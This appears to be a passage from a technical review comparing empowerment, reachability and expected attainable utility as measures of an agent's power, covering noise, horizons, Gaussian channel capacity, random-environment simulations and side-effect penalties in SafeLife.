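Process empowerment still did much better than open-loop empowerment in Tiomkin and colleagues' experiments. In "Windy Bridge", a three-cell bridge with water on both sides connects a small area to a large open one, and wind sometimes blows the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment dips on the bridge because many fixed sequences end in the water, so an agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment stays on the small side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two measures have the same average over all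 cells. As the wind gets stronger, both averages fall and the gap between them widens.

In a second test, a default controller pushed the agent down a hallway towards a U-shaped obstacle. Without noise, mixing in moves towards higher open-loop empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle, but this stopped working once random moves replaced one move in five. Process empowerment still worked at that noise level.

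These results show that reacting to the noise matters, but Tiomkin and colleagues didn't run a closed-loop version that leaves out the noise, so the experiments can't separate the effect of better control from that of counting noise as empowerment. Average process empowerment falls as the wind rises, which suggests that counting noise was not the main effect. A world where random events leave lasting traces, as the lottery does, would be a harder test.

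### Horizons and paths

Turner and colleagues object that the original definition uses a fixed horizon and leaves out the path to the final state. Both objections apply even without noise.

Empowerment can depend on the choice of horizon. Suppose a shuttle train starts at a junction, from which it can go to either of two sidings, and from a siding it can only return. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because it can end in either siding, and 0 over an even number, because it must end at the junction. POWER, by contrast, converges to 7/12 as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

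As a possible adjustment, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to the trajectories that stationary policies produce. A stationary policy chooses actions the same way each time the agent returns to a given state. The shuttle driver has two deterministic policies of this kind, always left and always right, so the capacity is 1 bit at every horizon. This measure leaves out plans such as alternating between the sidings, but no goal based on rewards for states requires them.

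The closed-loop versions give different values for the shuttle. Process empowerment equals the original when nothing is random, so it alternates between 1 and 0 bits. Directed information counts every choice of siding, so it reaches 5 bits in ten steps and keeps growing. With options that the agent can stop at any time, it can end in any of the three places, which gives 1.58 bits.

Ji and colleagues combine policies that react to the noise with a random stopping time, where the process continues after each step with probability γ. On the shuttle, this gives γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches half a bit as γ approaches 1. Their version uses the same discount rate as POWER, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a separate horizon.

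Using a random stopping time doesn't make empowerment measure control over the path. In the earlier example of two railways with stations and termini, one railway has a second set of points that lets the driver combine either station with either terminus. Ji and colleagues' empowerment is γ bits for both railways because the output is a single state, which can't show which station went with which terminus. Directed information distinguishes the two railways, as does Turner and colleagues' adjustment.

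Turner and colleagues' adjustment therefore deals with their objections and allows the agent to react. But it shares a weakness with directed information. In the coin example, the trajectory includes the coin, so an agent that ignores the coin still scores 1 bit. Turner and colleagues think POWER suits Markov decision processes better in any case, because it is built from optimal values.

### A slip on the last step

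Reacting can cancel only the noise that comes before the agent's last action. If the agent sees the coin and picks correctly, but the outcome then flips with probability 0.1 and the task ends, the agent cannot correct the flip.

| Coin example | Reachability | Open-loop empowerment (bits) | Closed-loop empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility with reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
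| Outcome flips one time in ten | 2 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.633 |

All three closed-loop versions give 0.531 bits here, and both scores are the same as for points that slip one time in ten. Once the agent can see the coin and react, the coin no longer affects the comparison, and the remaining difference is between the curved and straight responses to slips.

The measures also still rank some states in opposite orders when the agent can react. With a single action there is nothing to react to, so options, directed information and process empowerment all reduce to the original channel from action to next state. The three-way junction that works 85% of the time still has less empowerment but more expected attainable utility than two sidings the driver can reach with certainty. Adding a coin toss that the driver can see before acting and correct for would leave these closed-loop figures unchanged.

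Extra time helps only if the agent can keep a good result. If the cart can safely stay at the right siding once it gets there, giving the driver one chance to correct a wrong turning can cut the error from 10% to 1%. This raises empowerment to 0.919 bits and expected attainable utility to 0.663. If the cart has to pass through the faulty points again at every step, the last pass always carries a 10% risk of error, so empowerment stays at 0.531 bits however long the task lasts.

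## Why does empowerment need noise in a continuous world?

When positions, angles and speeds vary continuously, empowerment without noise is useless as a score because it gives almost every state the same value. A world without noise is therefore not the ideal case, even though noise has either lowered empowerment or left it unchanged in the examples so far.

Suppose a lever sets how far a cart rolls along a straight track, from 0 to 1 metre, and the cart always stops at exactly the distance set. A driver who picks one of 1,000 stopping points can send 9.97 bits, and a driver who picks one of a million can send 19.9 bits. The driver can divide the metre as finely as they like, so empowerment is infinite. It is also infinite for a lever with a range of only 1 millimetre. Salge and colleagues explain that a noiseless real number can hold an unlimited amount of information.

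With a finite list of actions, empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, but nearly every state reaches that maximum. If a motor has five settings and the agent plans three steps ahead, there are 125 sequences. Empowerment is 6.97 bits wherever all 125 lead to different states, whether those states are metres or nanometres apart. It is lower only where some sequences lead to exactly the same state, as they do once a bicycle has fallen over.

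For this reason, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, require transitions to be stochastic. When they simulate a deterministic system, they add a little random noise, which they interpret as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors.

### Noise as a unit of distance

Suppose the cart now stops within 5 centimetres of the lever's setting, with every error in that range equally likely. Settings 10 centimetres apart never produce the same stopping place, and there are 11 of them between 0 and 1 metre, so empowerment is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. For the lever with a range of 1 millimetre, 99% of trips end at a place that either extreme setting could have produced, and empowerment is 0.01 bits.

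The size of the error therefore determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. If the cart's error were at most half a millimetre either way, the two levers would give 9.97 bits and 1 bit of empowerment.

An analyst could instead divide the track into cells and treat each cell as one state, but this creates artificial differences between positions. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it appears to have a choice. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have none, even though it can move just as freely. The difference would be real only if the agent's own sensors rounded in this way.

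### The Gaussian channel

Researchers usually assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, which gives a simple formula for capacity. Let the agent choose a number A, which shifts the outcome by g × A, where g is the gain. Noise Z with mean 0 and variance N then adds to the result:

S = gA + Z

The actions also need a limit, because an agent that could make them arbitrarily large could overcome any noise. The usual limit is that the average of A² is at most P. Communication engineers call P the signal's power, which is unrelated to an agent's power over outcomes.

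For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum in the definition of entropy. The resulting differential entropy can be negative, but the difference between two such entropies is still a proper mutual information. A Gaussian with variance v has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πev), the highest possible for that variance. The outcome's variance is at most g²P + N, and an observer who knows the action is uncertain only about the noise, which has variance N. Subtracting the two entropies gives

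C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

The agent achieves this by drawing its actions from a Gaussian distribution with variance P. When the ratio of signal power to noise power, g²P/N, is 100, capacity is 3.33 bits, equivalent to about ten reliable options. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, halving the noise's standard deviation adds about 1 bit. When the noise is much stronger, capacity is about 0.72 × g²P/N, so halving the gain divides empowerment by four. Halving a small lead over chance had the same effect for the slipping points.

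### Dividing power among several directions

Most agents can influence several quantities at once. If the outcome depends linearly on the action, a standard matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition separates the problem into independent channels. Each direction of action then affects one direction of outcome, with its own gain gᵢ. If the noise is the same in all directions, the capacity is

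C = max over P₁, P₂, ... of Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ/N), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P

Salge and colleagues print this formula with the gain unsquared, but a signal's power grows with the square of the gain.

Extra power in direction i raises capacity at a rate proportional to 1/(N/gᵢ² + Pᵢ). This rate falls as Pᵢ grows, so the agent should put power where the rate is highest until another direction has the same rate, and then divide the rest so that the rates stay equal. The procedure is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, whose height in direction i is N/gᵢ². The water collects first where the floor is lowest, and directions with a high floor may get no power.

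Suppose an agent has total power 1, a strong direction with a squared gain of 100 and a weak one with a squared gain of 25.

| Noise variance | Power in the strong direction | Power in the weak direction | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 4.71 |
| 25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

At a noise variance of 1, the agent divides its power almost equally between the strong and weak directions. At a variance of 25, the weak direction adds only 0.009 bits, and above about 33 the agent doesn't use it.

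If the noise differs between directions, Salge and colleagues rescale the outcomes so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. This fails if any direction the agent can influence has no noise, because the agent could put all its power into that direction and empowerment would be infinite.

### A ranking that depends on the noise level

An agent with total action power 1 moves on a plane from one of two starting states. From state A, it can influence its position along a single line, with a squared gain of 100. From state B, it can influence its position in two perpendicular directions, with a squared gain of 36 in each. The same noise affects both coordinates of its final position.

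From A, the agent puts all its power into the one direction, so the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 100/N). From B, it puts half its power into each of the two directions. Each direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + 18/N), so the capacity is log₂(1 + 18/N).

For expected attainable utility, suppose that each goal's reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, where each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that actions have a length of at most 1. From A, the agent can move 10 units either way along its line, which earns 10 times the absolute value of the weight along that line, or 7.98 on average. From B, it can move 6 units in whichever direction suits the goal, which earns 6 times the length of the weight vector, or 7.52 on average.

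| Noise variance | Empowerment of A (bits) | Empowerment of B (bits) | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 10.81 | 7.98 | 7.52 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.25 | 7.98 | 7.52 |
| 5.06 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 7.98 | 7.52 |
| 25 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 7.98 | 7.52 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 7.98 | 7.52 |

Empowerment ranks B higher when the noise variance is below about 5.06 and A higher when it is above. When noise is low, more power in one direction brings little extra capacity, so a second direction adds more capacity than a higher gain does. When noise is high, capacity is nearly proportional to power, so splitting power between directions adds almost no capacity, and the state with the largest single gain has the higher empowerment.

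The noise has mean 0, so it averages out under a linear goal and the utilities don't change. They depend only on the widths of the two regions the agent can aim for, a line 20 units long and a disc 12 units across. Although its line is longer than the disc is wide, A is worth more under only about 59% of these goals.

With other goals, utility also depends on the noise. Suppose each goal rewards the agent for finishing near a target, with the reward falling off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the targets are spread evenly over a very wide area. At low noise, B has the higher utility, because the agent can aim directly at any target in a disc of 113 square units, whereas from A it can aim directly only at targets on a line. As noise increases, the agent loses a smaller share of its expected reward by aiming near a target instead of directly at it, and A overtakes B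 when the noise's standard deviation reaches about 39 units. The ranking by utility can therefore change too, but at a far higher noise level than the ranking by empowerment.

Support reachability can't distinguish A from B at any noise level above zero. Gaussian noise gives every region of the plane some probability, so the agent can "reach" all of them from either state, and even from a state where its actions do nothing. A stricter definition can distinguish A from B by counting a target as reachable only if the agent can finish within a set distance of it with at least a set probability, but the analyst has to choose both numbers. At a noise variance of 1, for example, an agent that aims straight at a target finishes within 1 unit of it with probability 0.39. From B it can aim straight at any target in the disc, but from A only at targets on the line.

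### How researchers chose the noise

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three simulated machines that a controller has to keep upright. The agent had no reward function and, at each step, chose the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment. The acrobot in the table is a two-part robot that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at its middle joint.

| Machine | Action sequences | Noise variance | Result |
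|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 125 | 0.01 | Swung up and stayed balanced |
| Bicycle | 125 | 0.001 | Stayed up from a wide range of starting positions |
| Acrobot | 243 | 0.01 | Swung up and balanced in a handstand |

The pendulum's path was close to optimal for the explicit goal of balancing as quickly as possible. For the acrobot, Jung and colleagues gave the agent a ready-made balancing action that works only near the handstand, so the agent had to discover how to swing up but not how to balance.

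The researchers chose the noise level by trial and error. With too little noise, every state scored close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions blurred together. The right level also depended on how far ahead the agent looked. Suppose an agent has two actions, which lead to positions 2 centimetres apart from one state and 20 centimetres apart from another. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, both states score 1 bit. With 5 centimetres they score 0.03 and 0.91 bits, and with 1 metre both score less than 0.01. An agent can clearly tell which state to prefer only at the middle setting. The experiments therefore show that some noise level produces sensible behaviour on each machine, but not that the behaviour would stay sensible at a different level.

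The noise also determined how much weight differences in one quantity had relative to differences in another. For the pendulum, the noise variance was 0.01 for both the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second. A difference of 0.1 radians therefore counted as much as a difference of 0.1 radians per second. Measuring time in another unit while still setting the variance to 0.01 would have changed the scores.

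In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves, using a model that gave a mean and a variance for each prediction. Jung and colleagues raised the scores of uncertain predictions towards the maximum so that the agent would explore. The agent settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes, while RMAX, a standard learning algorithm, took 23 to 165 but eventually did somewhat better on the explicit goal. The difference in speed can't be attributed to empowerment alone, because RMAX had to explore a grid of states exhaustively, while the empowerment agent's model could generalise from a few examples.

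Jung and colleagues' method was slow and needed a finite list of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, made the calculation much faster by treating the system as a linear Gaussian channel. They rescale the noise to variance 1, and the analyst chooses the power limit P instead. Capacity depends only on the ratio of P to the noise variance N, so raising the power limit has the same effect as lowering the noise.

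Their pendulum showed the same kind of reversal as states A and B. It typically swung up and came to rest upright, but with other settings it swung back and forth or stayed hanging. As the power limit rose, a new peak in empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and an agent that always moved towards higher empowerment stayed there. Salge and colleagues explain that only the largest gain matters at low power, while the combination of gains matters at high power. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor can stay at the bottom because it can reach everything from there anyway. This explanation is reasonable for a motor that really is stronger, but an analyst who raised the limit P only to adjust the calculation would get the same change in behaviour. They also question the use of a power limit, since a robot's motor usually has fixed upper and lower limits.

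The Gaussian approach is still in use. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, used Gaussian models with continuous actions and again found the highest empowerment where the pendulum stands upright and still. Salge, Glackin and Polani extended the linear method to noise that varies between states, which let them study several agents in one continuous system. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) still starts from water-filling. The standard method optimises only the spread of actions around zero, while the new framework also lets the average action affect the capacity.

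### Unlimited information in a tiny region

Without noise, infinite empowerment doesn't guarantee that the agent can change anything its goals depend on. Ji and colleagues prove this in their Proposition G.2. They give an agent K skills, each of which moves the agent in one step to a different target, where it stays. All K targets lie within a distance ε of some central point. As in their other results, the output is the state at a random stopping time. With probability γ the agent has moved by then, and the output identifies the skill exactly. Otherwise the output doesn't depend on the skill, so the information is γ log₂ K bits. This grows without limit as K increases, and a continuous range of targets makes it infinite.

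Now suppose goals are smooth, meaning that moving a distance d changes the reward by at most d. Any two targets are at most 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε, however many targets there are.

With γ = 0.9 and distances in metres, a million targets within 1 millimetre of a point give 17.9 bits of empowerment, but choosing among them changes the expected reward by at most 0.0018. Two targets 10 metres apart give only 0.9 bits, but the choice between them can change the expected reward by as much as 9.

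The lower bound on reward that Ji and colleagues prove for discrete states doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each state's reward is independent of the others. When goals are smooth, neighbouring states have nearly equal rewards, so Ji and colleagues warn against extending the bound to continuous spaces.

Noise removes the problem only if it is large enough. If the targets lie on a straight line and the agent always gets to move, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre cuts the information to less than 0.01 bits. With a standard deviation of 1 micrometre, about 9 bits remain, although the choice still makes almost no difference to any smooth goal. Precise motors and sensors can have errors far smaller than any distance that matters to a goal, so the score can stay high even with their true noise level.

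State A shows the same effect without a special construction. With an original noise variance of 1, its empowerment is 3.33 bits. If its gain and the noise's standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 1,000, the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change, so its empowerment stays the same. But its expected attainable utility under linear goals falls from 7.98 to 0.008.

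## How often do the measures disagree in simulations and trained agents?

Worked examples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. The commitment experiment by Ji and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it tested only variations of a single hand-built world. One way to estimate the frequency is to generate many random states and score each one with every measure.

### A thousand random environments

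Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, and each action leads in one step to one of five outcomes. These outcomes are also the person's possible goals. Each state is therefore a table with eight rows of five probabilities.

Each row came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probability distributions. When its concentration parameter α is 1, every way of dividing a row's probability among the five outcomes is equally likely. Lower values put most of the probability on one outcome, and higher values spread it almost evenly. Each entry averages 1/5 for any α, but its standard deviation falls from 0.28 when α is 0.2 to 0.16 when α is 1 and 0.08 when α is 5. The main run used an α of 1, so an action leads to its most likely outcome 46% of the time on average.

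Every state received three scores. The first was channel capacity, which here equals one-step empowerment. The second was goal revelation, the information that the outcome carries about the person's goal when they always choose the action most likely to achieve it. The third was the lower bound on goal revelation obtained by applying Fano's inequality to the attainment probabilities. In this setting, the bound rises with the sum of the five attainment probabilities, so the two rank states identically.

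Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the attainment-based bound 0.274 bits. The scores came in that order in all 50,000 states, as the theory requires. The attainment probabilities can be checked by hand. The best of eight random actions brings about a given outcome with probability 0.471 on average, so the probabilities for the five outcomes add up to about 2.36, whose logarithm is 1.24 bits. This is consistent with the average individual power of 1.228 bits that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report, because the average of a logarithm is slightly below the logarithm of the average.

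Identifying the goal exactly takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the outcome leaves about 1.83 bits unrevealed. Random outcomes account for 1.687 of these bits. The other 0.138 are lost because two goals sometimes call for the same action, which happened in about a third of the states.

### How often the rankings differ

Kendall's rank correlation between two rankings is the share of item pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs are reversed, and −1 if all are. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, so each correlation can be converted into a number of reversed pairs.

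| Scores compared | Kendall correlation | Reversed pairs out of 1,225 | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and revelation | 0.751 | 153 (12%) | 57.8% |
| Revelation and attainment-based bound | 0.619 | 233 (19%) | 41.8% |
| Capacity and attainment-based bound | 0.581 | 257 (21%) | Not reported |

Capacity and attainment therefore rank about one in five pairs of states in opposite orders. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't report how often the same state was best by both scores, and the other two percentages only narrow it to between 0 and 84%.

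They compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, but with 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time. Scores that missed the best state tended to miss it narrowly. The state with the highest attainment-based bound was at the 96.4th percentile for revelation on average, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity. An agent choosing freely among 50 such states would usually lose little by using the wrong score, though one that had to choose between two particular states would be at greater risk.

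Capacity and attainment disagree because of the pattern of errors, as with the two typewriters. The attainment probabilities set lower and upper limits on capacity that averaged 0.274 and 1.228 bits, a wide range.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also varied the number of outcomes, the number of actions and α, with 300 environments for each setting. The second row repeats the main setting, and its figures differ slightly from those above because the sample is smaller.

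| α | Outcomes | Actions | Correlation of capacity and revelation | Correlation of revelation and attainment-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.863 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.754 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.700 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 8 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.746 | 0.569 |

Agreement falls as the number of outcomes and actions grows. It rises when the rows are more concentrated, which makes sense because they are then closer to deterministic, and with deterministic rows all three scores would give the same ranking.

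Raising α from 1 to 5, which makes the rows more even, hardly changes the agreement between capacity and revelation but lowers the agreement between revelation and attainment. This is probably because capacity and revelation are both amounts of information, so when control is small, both shrink roughly with its square, while attainment shrinks in proportion to it. These runs didn't include a direct comparison of capacity and attainment.

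### Reachability can't rank these states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues didn't include support reachability, but its value follows from their design. A Dirichlet distribution gives every outcome a probability above zero, so every action can lead to all five outcomes. All 50 states therefore have a reachability of 5, so the measure can't rank them.

This is true even when α is 0.2 and the rows are highly concentrated. About 23% of the entries are then below 0.001, but each still counts as a reachable outcome.

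Counting only the outcomes that a person can bring about with some minimum probability would break the ties. With a minimum of one half, a person in the main setting can bring about two of the five outcomes on average. But different minimums would produce different rankings, and there is no reason in the simulation to prefer one over another.

### What the simulation leaves out

The attainment score is a form of expected attainable utility for an unusual distribution of goals, in which each of five equally likely goals gives a reward of 1 for a different outcome and 0 for the other four. Expected attainable utility is then the sum of the attainment probabilities divided by five. With independent uniform rewards, the ranking can change, because a person may care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about getting one particular good one.

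Suppose one button leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.6 and another leads to outcome 2 with probability 0.6. Both lead to outcome 3 the rest of the time. We then add a third button that leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability.

| Buttons | Sum of attainment probabilities | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility, independent uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 1.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
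| All three | 1.6 | 0.610 | 0.627 |

The third button doesn't make any outcome more attainable, so the attainment score stays the same. But it is the best choice for about 27% of goals, because it is the only button that avoids outcome 3. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often capacity disagrees with expected attainable utility under random rewards.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that their environments favour agreement between the measures. Every outcome is a possible goal, so a state can't gain capacity from outcomes that nobody cares about. The person knows what every action does, so no interface leads them to the wrong goal. Irrelevant outcomes or a misleading interface could each eliminate the agreement, as their seven-switch example shows for irrelevant outcomes.

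The environments last one step, so people cannot react to noise or try again. A program computed every score from the true probabilities, so no agent had to learn anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude wrote the code, which they have published. They compared the capacities of the first 150 states with those from an independent solver and found almost no difference.

### When the training reward is biased

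Agents that learn from experience usually have to estimate their empowerment, and random transitions can distort the estimate. Two studies from 2020 are early examples of training under random transitions, one on an empowerment estimate and the other on a penalty based on attainable utility.

Gregor and colleagues proposed two versions of Variational Intrinsic Control. In the explicit version, the designer fixes the number of options in advance, and the agent draws one before it starts to move. In one gridworld test, the agent had 30 options and a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction after each step. In the implicit version, an option is the whole trajectory of states and actions until the agent stops, so the designer doesn't have to limit the number of options.

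Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that the implicit version's reward is biased when transitions are random. The mutual information between the trajectory and its final state f is the average of two sums over the steps:

Σ log₂( p(aₜ | hₜ, f) / p(aₜ | hₜ) ) + Σ log₂( p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) )

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. The first sum measures how much the final state reveals about the agent's actions, and the second how much it reveals about the chance events along the way. The original reward includes only the first sum. Omitting the second makes no difference in a deterministic world, where it is zero.

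With random dynamics, the omitted part can be large. If an agent must complete a step to reach a room, and that step succeeds 70% of the time, it contributes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. Ten such steps contribute 5.1 bits. Kwon concludes that the bias builds up over a trajectory, so it affects distant destinations most.

Kwon's correction learns a model of the transitions and adds the second sum to the reward. The paper compares the original algorithm with two versions of this correction. All three quickly reached the maximum score in small deterministic worlds. In random versions of those worlds, only the two corrected algorithms reached it.

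A larger test used a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms, where each move failed 30% of the time and left the agent in place. The corrected algorithm reached every room, but the original didn't reach the distant ones. Kwon then added external rewards of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other, with a small penalty per step. The corrected agent learned to head for the special room, and to enter the nearest ordinary room if failed moves put the special room out of reach. With the original algorithm, the agent just went to the closest room.

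### What the correction adds

The corrected reward is accurate for the quantity Kwon chose, but that quantity doesn't distinguish an agent's control from luck. A trajectory includes its final state, so knowing the trajectory leaves no uncertainty about that state. The mutual information between them therefore equals the entropy of the final state, and Kwon scores agents by this entropy in the experiments. Some assistance methods used the same kind of score, the variety of end states, as a shortcut for empowerment.

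In the pure lottery room, the original reward averages 0 bits, which is the room's true empowerment. The corrected reward averages 6.64 bits, all of which comes from the draw.

The random tree world, one of Kwon's test worlds, shows the same effect. In a single move, choosing left moves the agent left with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. Choosing right moves it left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves it in place.

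| Behaviour | Entropy of the final state (bits) | Part due to the action (bits) | Part due to chance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses right | 1.371 | 0 | 1.371 |
| Chooses right 38% of the time | 1.085 | 0.116 | 0.970 |

The second behaviour achieves the channel capacity of 0.116 bits. Kwon's score ranks it below always choosing right, even though an action that is always the same carries no information. For a single move, the term Kwon calls a bias is therefore the contribution of luck.

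The 35-room results are better evidence of control. Failed moves there mostly delay the agent instead of carrying it somewhere new, so it has to steer to reach a wide range of rooms. The test with outside rewards also shows that the corrected agent could respond to bad luck. Kwon presents the results as learning curves and maps, without separating the effects of the agent's actions from those of chance.

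The bias result applies only to the implicit version. In the explicit version, the agent draws its option before any chance event, so the option doesn't depend on how those events turn out.

### A side-effect penalty with random events

Attainable utility preservation uses attainable utility to limit what an agent disturbs. It lowers the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could do at some other goal, which designers call the auxiliary goal. With one auxiliary goal, the agent receives

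R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the agent's task, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Q(s, a) is the best expected total reward for the auxiliary goal after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

This design avoids a problem with relative reachability, which can penalise an agent for bad luck when it uses a fresh random draw for the baseline. Both Q values are averages over chance, so the result of a particular draw doesn't matter if the agent has learned the values accurately. Suppose again that a person eats the sushi on a conveyor belt with probability q. If the agent does something unrelated, both values include the same chance that the sushi disappears, so the penalty is zero. If the agent takes the sushi away to save it, it changes that chance and can incur a penalty. The penalty can still miss delayed damage, because the comparison restarts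 from the current state at every step.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The game's designers had written in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that such penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

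The agent had to either create grey cells in marked areas or remove red ones. The task reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects as the difference between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. In one of the four tasks, "spawners" created yellow cells at random.

The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The researchers used that number as the auxiliary reward rather than choosing one by hand. The agent spent the next million steps learning its Q values, then trained on the penalised reward for 3.9 million steps. The comparison agent used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty. Each task used four sets of eight levels, with 18 training runs in total.

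| Task | Random spawners | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | No | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | No | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | No | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, spawners | Yes | 39% | 111% |

The penalty therefore still worked when random events kept changing the level. The easy task is the spawner task without the spawners, so these two tasks are the closest to a controlled comparison. The penalty removed 72% of PPO's side effects without spawners and 61% with them. The training schedules also differed, so spawners may not explain the whole gap.

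A simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start of the level, did much worse with random events. In two of the tasks without spawners, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the one using attainable utility. With spawners, it wandered erratically and usually earned no task reward, probably because the spawners kept changing cells and the agent was penalized for changes it hadn't caused. Comparing the sushi with its starting state creates the same problem.

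These results support using attainable utility to compare an action with doing nothing. They provide much less evidence about expected attainable utility as a measure of power, because the penalty used one learned goal instead of an average over many. In further tests without spawners, Turner and colleagues found to their surprise that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. They also tested the agents on the same levels used in training, and their appendix suggests that the results depended on which levels the game happened to generate.

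### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have trained agents on empowerment in larger environments, but have compared them mainly with other empowerment agents. In 2025, Tiomkin and colleagues compared open-loop empowerment with process empowerment under random wind. They didn't include an agent that sought reachable states or attainable utility.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two policies together. One learns a set of distinguishable skills, and the number of bits these skills convey about later states gives a lower estimate of empowerment. The other learns to go to states where this estimate is high. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game about gathering resources and fighting enemies, agents trained this way learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

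In the survival game, the researchers chose to measure empowerment only over the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent would have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health on purpose. The experiments also covered a simulated ant that kicks a ball and a gripper that moves blocks. Both comparison methods, VIM and LatentGCE, seek open-loop empowerment, so the results show that agents can pursue empowerment at this scale, but not that it is a better guide than the other measures.

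*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour alone. It adds a fixed amount of random noise to the agent's actions. Without the noise, K skills in a deterministic continuous world would give γ log₂ K bits of empowerment in every state where their paths never met. Jung and colleagues also solved this problem by adding noise.

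Garg and colleagues use their empowerment estimates to guide exploration towards goals and compare them with those of other empowerment estimators. To calibrate empowerment, they add noise that comes from the agent's own actions and choose its size for each dataset. The comparison doesn't test whether a measure other than empowerment would rank the states differently.

A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no study that trained agents on reachability, empowerment and expected attainable utility in the same noisy environment, and so no measurement of how often their behavior would differ. The random-state simulation compares scores without training agents, Kwon's experiments compare estimates of one kind of mutual information, and the SafeLife experiments test a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal.
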